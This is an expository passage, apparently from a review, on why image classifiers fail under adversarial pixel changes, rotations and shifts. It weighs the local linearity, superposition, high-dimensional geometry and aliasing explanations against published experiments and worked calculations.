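Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker achieves this by moving every chosen value by the full ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack moves each value in proportion to its weight. In both cases, the smallest budget that can change the label is |f(x)| divided by the q-th root of the bracketed sum. Godfrey and colleagues proved this for any ℓp budget.

A random choice of d terms out of n contains, on average, a share d/n of the total of |wᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root, the largest change in the score is about

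ε · (d/n)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q

The attack succeeds if this is at least |f(x)|. The weights and the test pictures stay the same throughout, so the success rate depends only on ε(d/n)^(1/q). An attacker with fewer directions can make up for them with a larger budget:

| Pixel values the attacker controls | Increase in ℓ∞ budget | Increase in ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
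| 1% | 100 times | 10 times |

The formula describes an average over random choices, and taking the root adds a further approximation when q is greater than 1. With few directions, individual choices can differ widely. For example, the five-pixel linear scorer has weights 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, −1.5 and 0.4 and a starting score of 0.6. If pixel values can go below 0 and above 1, an ℓ∞ attack on all five pixels needs an ε of 0.16. The formula gives 0.41 for an attack on two random pixels, but the actual value is 0.24 for the first and fourth pixels and 1.0 for the second and fifth.

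### Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Godfrey and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, all with ordinary training. For each picture, they selected a new random set of pixel values and ran 16 steps of PGD, changing only those values. They repeated this for many combinations of budget and number of pixel values.

When Godfrey and colleagues plotted the success rate against ε, each number of pixel values gave a different curve. When they plotted it against ε · d/n for ℓ∞ attacks, or ε√(d/n) for ℓ2 attacks, the curves nearly coincided on all three datasets. A formula from a linear model worked well for a 50-layer network, which is good evidence that the network's response to these attacks is close to linear. Most of the tests used individual pixel values as the directions. Godfrey and colleagues also tried directions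 that mix all the pixels at random and got similar results, but they tested these only on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget.

On ImageNet, the success rate of ℓ∞ attacks dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the pixel values. Controlling a tenth of the values is equivalent to having a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget, and a network with ordinary training is so vulnerable that a tenth of the budget is often enough to fool it. The formula does not single out 10%, and this threshold should be higher for a more robust network or a smaller budget.

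The formula works less well for an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Here q is infinite, so the exponent 1/q is zero and the number of directions should make no difference. In the experiments this was roughly true when the attacker controlled a large share of the pixel values, but not when the share was small. The best ℓ1 attack on a linear model uses the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight, and a small random set of pixel values will usually not include it.

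Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already proved the ℓ2 version of the result in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), for directions that mix all the pixels at random. Their proof also covers nonlinear classifiers, as long as the boundary between two labels is nearly flat. They measured the smallest change that altered a network's label, first with all directions available and then with only 1% of them. The formula predicts that the second change is 10 times as large as the first. For each of four combinations of network and dataset, the average ratio was between 10.4 and 11.

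### Three random directions in a photograph

Rotation and shift give an attacker three settings, so the natural comparison is a pixel attack with three random directions. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the ℓ2 budget would have to grow by a factor of

√(150,528 / 3) = √50,176 = 224

The factor equals the width of the picture because the three directions cancel the three colour values per pixel.

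Suppose that an attack needs an ℓ2 change of 0.5 when it can use all directions. With only three random directions, it would need a change of about 112. Spread over the whole picture, that is typically 0.29 per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, which anyone would see as heavy noise. If the three directions were instead single colour values of pixels, even changing each from 0 to 1 would give an ℓ2 change of only 1.7.

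The figure of 224 is a typical value with a wide spread. For a linear classifier with two labels, one in twenty random choices of three directions would give a factor below about 140, and one in twenty would give one above about 650. The figure also applies the formula far outside the range that Fawzi and colleagues tested. Three directions are 0.002% of the total, and the smallest share they tried was 500 times larger. Their proof also requires a flatter boundary as the number of directions falls, because the attacker has to travel farther to reach the boundary.

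### Why rotations and shifts succeed anyway

Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over small rotations and shifts more than halved a network's accuracy on ImageNet, although these transformations have only three parameters. Changing pixels along three random directions would rarely fool a network. Rotations and shifts differ from the attack in the formula in how far they move the picture through pixel space, in the shape of their path, and in their directions.

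A rotation can move an image a very large ℓ2 distance. If it changes each pixel value by 0.2, as is plausible for a detailed photograph, the distance is 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78. That is more than 150 times the 0.5 in the example above, and about 70% of the 112 needed with three random directions. A person accepts the change because the picture still looks like a photograph, whereas random noise of the same size would be obvious.

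The path also bends at every whole pixel, as in the five-pixel example, so three settings can change the picture in far more than three directions. Shifting a single white pixel ten places on a black background leaves the picture an ℓ2 distance of only 1.4 from the original, but the path between them is ten times as long and runs in ten different directions. An attacker with three fixed directions can only combine the same three changes.

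A rough calculation shows how much trying many pictures could help. Suppose the 775 pictures in Engstrom and colleagues' grid lay in independent random directions from the original, each at a distance of 78. For a linear score, the most harmful picture would typically do as much damage as an unrestricted attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.64, which is more than the 0.5 needed. Neighbouring pictures in the grid resemble each other, so the number of independent tries is smaller. With 50 independent tries, the equivalent budget would be about 0.45, below the 0.5 needed.

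Finally, transformations do not move a picture in random directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) shows that an attack's success depends on how much of the gradient lies within the directions available to the attacker. For a linear classifier, if a share α of the gradient's length lies there, the attacker needs an ℓ2 budget 1/α times as large. Three random directions in a 224-by-224 colour photograph typically capture about 1/224 of the length, but well-chosen ones can capture much more. If α were 0.05, the budget would grow by a factor of 20 rather than about 224.

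A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many different pictures. Dohmatob and colleagues explain that this works because the gradients for different pictures tend to share a few directions. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that attacks remain nearly as effective when they use only smooth patterns, unless the range of patterns is very narrow. A shift changes a picture most at its edges, which a network needs to recognise objects, so a shift may well capture more of the gradient than a random direction would, though the experiments on random directions don't show how much more.

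Local linearity therefore explains pixel attacks well. Many small effects add up to an error within a tiny budget, and the slopes stay useful over most of that distance, so a gradient attack can find the error. Local linearity explains much less about transformations. A distance of 78 is far beyond the range in which anyone has shown networks to be nearly linear. The formula also gives only the budget an attacker needs, not whether a gradient search would succeed. A search over shifts can get stuck even on the five-pixel scorer, which is exactly linear.

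### Features packed into too few dimensions

Local linearity also does not explain why networks learn weights that are so easy to exploit. A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent features, such as "has fur" or "contains a wheel". Many researchers think that a network represents a feature as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer outputs. A layer with 500 outputs can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

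Interference between features does little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. An attacker, however, can activate many features together, and their small effects add up just as the effects of many small pixel changes do. For example, if a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.05, the feature's reading rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.

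Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. Such a model stores more features, and so has more superposition, when each feature is rarely active. They varied how often the features were active and found that models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

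Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild the layer outputs of 18-layer ImageNet networks from a small number of features. The outputs of adversarially trained networks were easier to rebuild, which could mean that these networks have less superposition or that their outputs are simpler in some other way. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128.

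*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of small model to study what adversarial training removes. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting tested. This fits the idea that adversarial training discards features that a small change can overwhelm. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the models were trained to minimise squared error, so losing a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much error as losing a strong one. Useful features in real photographs may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

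Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to decide which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. They forced the information through a layer with fewer numbers than there were groups, so the groups' representations overlapped, which is called superposition. The changes that PGD found closely matched the ones they had calculated from these overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In any linear network, however, the best attack follows directly from the weights, with or without superposition, so this match is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it looks. Their control experiment is stronger evidence, because 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack when the layer had room for every group.

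They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the output had only two numbers, the overlaps between the ten labels' directions predicted how an attack would affect labels other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one per label, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks on the ten-number networks still succeeded, so overlaps between the labels cannot be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

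Local linearity explains how small input changes accumulate. Superposition mostly adds to this account by offering a possible reason why a network would be sensitive to so many of them. The experiments all use small, freely chosen changes to the inputs, so they do not test whether interference also causes errors under rotation and translation.

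## The view that high-dimensional geometry places errors near every input

A rival to the local linearity account attributes pixel attacks to the geometry of the space that contains the pictures, rather than to the weights a network has learned. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a region that holds a small share of all the points can lie close to nearly every other point. If a classifier's errors fill such a region, most pictures have an error nearby, whatever the classifier's design. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure. The theorems that apply it to classifiers require pictures to be spread through pixel space in a way that real photographs do not seem to be.

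### Concentration of measure on a sphere

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045. If one coordinate measures height above the equator, 95% of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, between heights of −0.09 and 0.09.

On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap around the north pole that holds 1% of the surface reaches about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface lies near the pole that the cap has to reach 84 degrees, just 6 degrees short of the equator. If the sphere has radius 1, a typical point is about 0.1 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

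An isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about the least a set of a given size can grow when it is enlarged by a given distance. On a sphere, caps grow the least, so any other set covering 1% of the surface is, on average, at least as close to a random point as a cap of the same size.

### Error rates and distances on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. A classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Suppose it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

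Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 10 million raises the limit only to 0.23.

The theorem holds for every classifier that makes some errors, but it assumes the points are spread evenly over the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD restricted to the sphere still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

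On this task, a classifier can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. With unlimited training data, a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

### A theorem for pictures in a cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 place pictures in a cube, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result there. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some limit U, and that the classifier assigns that class's label to at most half of the cube. For a random picture from the class, there is then a probability of at least

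1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its label after some change with an ℓ2 size of at most ε. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected from the proof.

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes, which is at least half. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube bounds the total volume of the points more than ε from this part by e^(−πε²) / (2πε). Only these points are safe, and the density of the class is at most U, so the safe share of its pictures is at most U times that bound.

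The number of dimensions n enters the formula only when the change is measured per pixel value, as the mean squared change γ = ε²/n. A 96-by-96 colour picture has 27,648 pixel values. If γ is 0.0001, a pixel value typically changes by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range. Then ε² is 2.76, ε is 1.66, and e^(−πε²) / (2πε) is about 0.000016. With a density limit of 1, at least 99.998% of inputs are either wrong already or have an adversarial example nearby. For a 32-by-32 colour picture and the same γ, the same calculation gives at least 89%.

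A density limit of 1 is an extreme case in which every picture in the cube is equally likely, so each class consists of random noise and no classifier can tell the classes apart. If two classes fill opposite halves of the cube, U is 2 and a perfect classifier exists. The theorem still gives 99.997%, but a changed picture that crosses the boundary now belongs to the other class. Shafahi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's label, even when the true label changes too.

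People still recognise an object after its pixel values change by 1%. If their judgement sets the true label, real classes cannot fill the cube like this.

### Classes that occupy almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this objection into a theorem. They scaled the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small volume.

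A picture is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies more than ε inside the region with its label. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the points more than 0.01 below the surface make up 0.99^3072 of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Other shapes with the same volume have even less of it that far from the surface. A classifier can therefore be robust only on pictures that lie in these tiny inner parts of its regions.

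Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might share the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. The classifier can then give every point within ε of a class's region that class's label. They did not show that training would find such a classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this confinement to a small volume localisation, and very little of it is enough to make the cube bound useless. In the 96-by-96 example, the bound falls to zero when U reaches about 62,000. A class spread evenly over the cube, except that no pixel value exceeds 0.9996, has a higher U than that. Its pictures would be hardly any safer, though, because the same argument works inside the slightly smaller cube. A robust classifier may or may not exist when the bound is useless.

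### How spread out real pictures are

Researchers have tried to measure concentration directly in collections of photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for measuring it from samples, and reported a large gap between the robustness of the best robustly trained networks and the limit that concentration sets.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans widened that gap in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They looked for a region that holds about 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, roughly the error rate of a good classifier, and has as few other pictures as possible within the budget of 8/255. The best region they found held 5.2% of the pictures, or 6.3% after expansion by the budget. A classifier that made all its errors in that region would keep 93.7% accuracy under any pixel attack within the budget, so concentration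 does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be fragile. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST, where a region with 1% of the digits could be 6.59 away from the average picture, but an ordinary network's nearest error was only 1.3 away.

Nobody knows whether training could produce such a classifier. The region is chosen without using labels, so it may contain many pictures that are easy to recognise, while real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous ones. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore considered only regions where human labellers often disagreed. The resulting upper limits on robustness were much lower, which suggests that ambiguous pictures account for part of the gap.

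Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localisation changes with resolution. For each class, they fitted a box around the pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. From its volume they computed a localisation rate

λ = −ln(volume) / n

so that the volume is e^(−λn). On VegSeed, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, the average rate rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. In terms of the box, the average side (the geometric mean) shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The rate also rose on their other two datasets. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases.

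A class inside such a box has a density limit of at least e^(λn). The bound multiplies this limit by e^(−πnγ), so it gives a result above zero only if γ is at least about λ/π, which is 0.25 for λ = 0.80 and 0.93 for λ = 2.91. An attacker can turn any picture uniform grey with a mean squared change of 0.25 or less. The bound is therefore uninformative for changes small enough to leave the seeds visible.

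The exact rates are less certain. To get enough pictures for the calculation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. For pictures of 96 by 96 pixels, that is barely more than the number of dimensions, so the box may be thin in some directions only because there are too few pictures. This probably exaggerates the rise in λ. But at 96 by 96 and a γ of 0.0001, λ would have to be more than 7,000 times smaller for the bound to rise above zero.

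Much of the localisation is also common to all the pictures. At 96 by 96, the whole VegSeed collection has a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for the average class. Pal and colleagues also need the classes to be far apart for a robust classifier, and a small volume for each class does not show that they are.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Since the theorems could not settle the question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked real networks. They shrank large pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of pixel values varied 39-fold. Besides VegSeed, they used Food-30, which has photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten AI image generators made a picture.

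They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four sizes, four network designs and four approaches to defence (ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and noise removal from the input). For each network, they recorded the mean squared change at which PGD could fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each size, in units of 0.00001, with the equivalent ℓ2 distance, √(nγ).

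| | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, mean squared change | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| VegSeed, ℓ2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, mean squared change | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Food-30, ℓ2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, mean squared change | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ResynthDB, ℓ2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

On VegSeed, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 15, from 0.000667 to 0.0000432. Part of this drop comes from comparing different designs, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at the smallest size and a ResNet50 at the others. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 alone, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 5.6, from 0.000242 to 0.0000432.

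As resolution increased on VegSeed, the attacker made a smaller change to each pixel value but changed many more values, and the total ℓ2 distance rose from about 2.9 to 4.6. The attack therefore got harder as measured by ℓ2 distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as resolution increases, which is true of the change per pixel value.

### Which measure of change is apt

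Mean squared change is the better measure for comparing resolutions. It is closer to what a viewer notices, since a larger picture with the same amount of noise in each pixel does not look noisier. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about enlarged pictures shows that it is also a fair standard for what a classifier could achieve.

Like Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, they enlarged images by copying pixels, in this case turning each pixel of an MNIST digit into a b × b block. A classifier can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small digits. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the large digits need not be easier to attack per pixel than the small ones. Measured by the ℓ2 norm, the best classifier for the large digits can withstand changes b times as large as the best classifier for the small ones. Adversarially trained networks roughly followed this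 pattern, but ordinarily trained networks again became more vulnerable as the images grew.

The same reasoning applies to the seeds. One can shrink a 256-by-256 photograph by averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels, then give the result to the best 64-by-64 network. If the shrunken pictures resemble those the network trained on, fooling it on 90% of them should take a mean squared change of at least 0.000667, which is what PGD needed at 64 by 64. For the best network trained at 256 by 256, the figure was only 0.0000736, about a ninth as much. Shrinking would lower accuracy somewhat on unattacked pictures, since the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate. But the comparison suggests that high resolution does not force classifiers to be this vulnerable, and that training failed to find more robust ones.

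Total ℓ2 distance is the natural measure for the cube theorem, because n does not appear in the theorem when the change is written as ε. If U also stayed the same, the theorem would guarantee errors within the same ℓ2 distance at every resolution, and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold between the smallest and largest sizes. It actually fell about 15-fold, 6-fold and 23-fold on the three datasets. But U grows enormously with resolution, so even a 39-fold fall would not have confirmed the theorem.

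### Directions that training leaves open

Localisation and vulnerability could rise together if photographs vary in relatively few directions, because the training data would then do little to constrain how a network responds to changes in the others. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the gap between the number of pixel values and the number of directions in which the data vary grows, the networks become easier to attack, although their accuracy on ordinary data does not fall.

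Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each label. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident in the chosen label. A large sample of inputs made this way varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. They argue that each label's region fills so much of the space that every picture is close to every label's region. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

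However, it is unclear whether the high dimension causes the vulnerability or results from it. If a tiny change is enough to make a fragile network classify random noise as a cat, the resulting images are still mostly noise and vary in nearly every dimension. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise, so the resulting images would vary in fewer dimensions.

A local version of the geometric argument needs no assumption about how photographs are distributed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise to a single picture, so they knew the distribution exactly. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, a noisy CIFAR-10 picture is typically 5.54 from the original. For any classifier that gets 1% of these noisy pictures wrong, at least half of all the noisy pictures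 must lie within 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 0.23, of an error.

The same distance follows for the original picture only if the boundary is roughly flat, as it is under local linearity. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this prediction. Geometry thus explains how a network that makes occasional errors under heavy noise can also make errors very close to the original picture, but not why it makes errors under noise at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

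### Why three settings are too few

All these theorems concern whether errors exist nearby, and they do not show that an attacker can find them. Shafahi and colleagues note that the search could be hard if, for example, the loss surface is flat. Geometry therefore does not explain why gradient attacks on pixel values work so well, or why PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses.

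The theorems apply even less to rotations and shifts, because a family with three parameters is not high-dimensional. With so few parameters, a small set of errors can be far from most of the range. Suppose a network fails on 1% of the allowed transformations, all with angles between 29.4 and 30 degrees. A random setting is then about 29 degrees from the nearest error on average. Gilmer and colleagues' experiments also fit the idea that dimension matters. When they trained their two-layer network on spheres in 10 to 90 dimensions, PGD eventually found no errors, though some may have remained.

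A rotated photograph is still a point in the high-dimensional cube, so it too may have errors close by. But an attacker who can only rotate and shift the photograph cannot make the small pixel changes needed to reach them, so the attack succeeds only if the transformed picture is itself misclassified. In the two-sphere experiment, the network appeared to misclassify fewer than 1 point in 10 million. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 searches of 775 random points, the number in Engstrom and colleagues' grid, would find an error, even though a typical point on the inner sphere had an error within a distance of about 0.18.

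Engstrom and colleagues found that errors under rotation and shift are common, even with a single random transformation per picture. Concentration of measure can explain how rare errors come to lie near almost every input, but not why a network fails on so many slightly rotated or shifted pictures.

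## The view that transformation failures come from image sampling and training photographs

Engineers long expected image classifiers to ignore small shifts, because the most common design applies the same operations at every position in an image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) attributes real networks' failure to do so to two causes. Networks skip positions as they process an image, and they learn from photographs whose subjects tend to be near the middle and similar in size. Unlike local linearity and concentration of measure, this account addresses transformations directly, but it does not explain why pixel attacks succeed.

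### Skipped positions and aliasing

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter computes how well the pixels match a pattern, such as a vertical edge, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. If the image shifts by one pixel, the feature map shifts by one position too, apart from effects at the border. This property is called equivariance. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling). The average does not depend on where the pattern was, so the output should be invariant to shifts.

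To save computation, convolutional networks shrink their feature maps, usually by keeping only every second position in each direction. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a one-dimensional signal to show how a shift can then change the result. Suppose a layer outputs the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh gives 0, 1, 0, 1, with an average of 0.5. If the signal shifts by one step, the same four positions hold 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average is 1.

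The signal is the sum of a constant 0.75, a slow wave that repeats every four positions, and a fast wave that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Keeping every second position samples the fast wave only at its lows or only at its highs. The fast wave then looks like a constant, an effect called aliasing, and it lowers the average to 0.5 or raises it to 1. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each cycle of a signal's fastest wave, but here there is only one. Azulay and Weiss proved that global average pooling stays invariant to shifts if the feature map meets this condition.

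A shift of two steps leaves the average in the example unchanged because each kept value moves to another kept position. Each further halving of the feature map doubles the shift required. A network that halves its feature maps five times is guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, which make up one in 1,024 of all combined horizontal and vertical shifts. Engstrom and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels on ImageNet, so this guarantee covered none of their shifted pictures.

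Azulay and Weiss also trained a small CIFAR-10 network that never skips positions. Shifting an image never changed the label the network gave it, and the network's accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with skipping. This is good evidence that skipping causes the problem, but avoiding it requires too much computation for large images.

### Failure rates for one-pixel changes

To find out how often large networks fail, Azulay and Weiss tested six trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs, making one-pixel changes in four ways. In the first, they cut a random square from a photograph, resized it to fit the network, and moved the square one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random in a black 224-by-224-pixel frame, and moved it by one pixel. The third was the same as the second, except that they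 filled the black area with colours blended from nearby pixels. In the fourth, they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

The label changed in up to about 30% of cases, although nobody had searched for a harmful change. The rate depended on the test and on how the network had been trained. With a 50-layer ResNet from the Keras software library, the label changed for 14% of the moved squares and 29% of the photographs in black frames. With a network of the same design from the PyTorch library, the rates were 6% and 20%.

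Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar format, because the networks had not trained on small photographs in black frames. They therefore distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant network gives any picture and its shifted copy the same label, whereas a partially invariant network does this only for pictures similar to its training data. The black-frame tests show that the networks are not fully invariant, but they don't show whether the networks are partially invariant.

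When the photograph nearly filled the frame, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When the photograph was around 100 pixels in size, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30%.

### Photographer bias

Standard training already uses random crops, which show the same object in slightly different places. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for pictures like the training photographs, which cover a narrow range of positions and sizes. They marked the eyes in ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that most of the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. Statistical tests on the other categories also showed strong biases toward certain positions and sizes.

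They then scored how typical each test picture was by comparing its features in a ResNet with those of the ten most similar training pictures. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label of the most typical pictures, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the crops that resemble those used in training.

This result fits photographer bias, but unusual pictures are also harder to classify. If a network gives two labels nearly equal probability, almost any change to the image can change its prediction. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence also predicted sensitivity to shifts, though less well than typicality did, so difficulty probably explains part of the pattern.

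Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, added the same plain border to training and test pictures so that the test format was familiar. The test pictures could then move up to 8 pixels in each direction without losing content. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet trained without shifts scored 91.5% on centred pictures and 88.0% at the worst position. After training with random flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels, it scored between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position, so the small training shifts also protected against larger ones.

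Skipped positions caused only part of the drop. A version of the ResNet that used batch normalisation, a different method of rescaling its internal values, fell from 90.9% to 81.8% when trained without shifts.

Gunasekar measured average accuracy at each position, which can stay the same while the network starts to mislabel some pictures and correctly label others. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the claim that training on shifts teaches little, though they seem to. Zhang compared labels picture by picture and found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on shifted pictures still gave different labels to two random shifts of the same picture 3.4% of the time.

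### Blurring before sampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes the fast waves. Zhang built this into networks by replacing each value in a feature map with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, just before the step that skips positions. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the example becomes:

| | Kept values before the shift | Kept values after the shift |
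|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) |
| Blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (average 0.75) |
| Blur, then subtract 0.75 and apply a ReLU | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 (average 0.125) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (average 0) |

Blurring makes the averages equal, but the individual values still differ. In the last row, a ReLU has turned the negative values into zero, so the averages differ again. Enough blurring would guarantee invariance in a purely linear network, but Azulay and Weiss showed that even a perfect blur doesn't guarantee it in a network with ReLUs.

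Blurring helps somewhat. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet gave two random shifts of a picture the same label 89.2% of the time without blurring and 91.3% of the time with it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks that used blurring on small photographs in frames, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

Blurring also made networks more stable under rotation, although Zhang had not designed it for that. In short clips of a slowly rotating picture, the predicted label changed between consecutive frames 6.8% of the time without blurring and 5.7% with it. For shifting pictures, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. Aliasing seems to contribute to failures under rotation too, but most of the label changes remained after blurring.

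### Choosing the sampling grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solved the problem for one kind of shift. A layer that keeps every second position can keep either the odd or the even ones, and a one-step shift swaps the two sets. Their method keeps the set with more energy, which is the sum of its squared values. In the unblurred example, the energies are 2 and 4, so the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The same rule works for pictures, which have four possible sets because they have two dimensions.

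The surviving values differ only in position, so a ReLU treats them identically. If the network ends with global average pooling, its output does not change. This holds even before training, because the invariance comes from the design. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet with this method gave shifted copies the same label 100% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary network and 87.9% for the most strongly blurred one. The method can fail if two sets have exactly equal energy, but such ties are rare.

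Later work refined the method. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that how far the feature map moves depends on which set the layer selects, so the layer is not equivariant in the usual sense. This is harmless for a classifier that averages over positions. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the energy rule with one learned from data.

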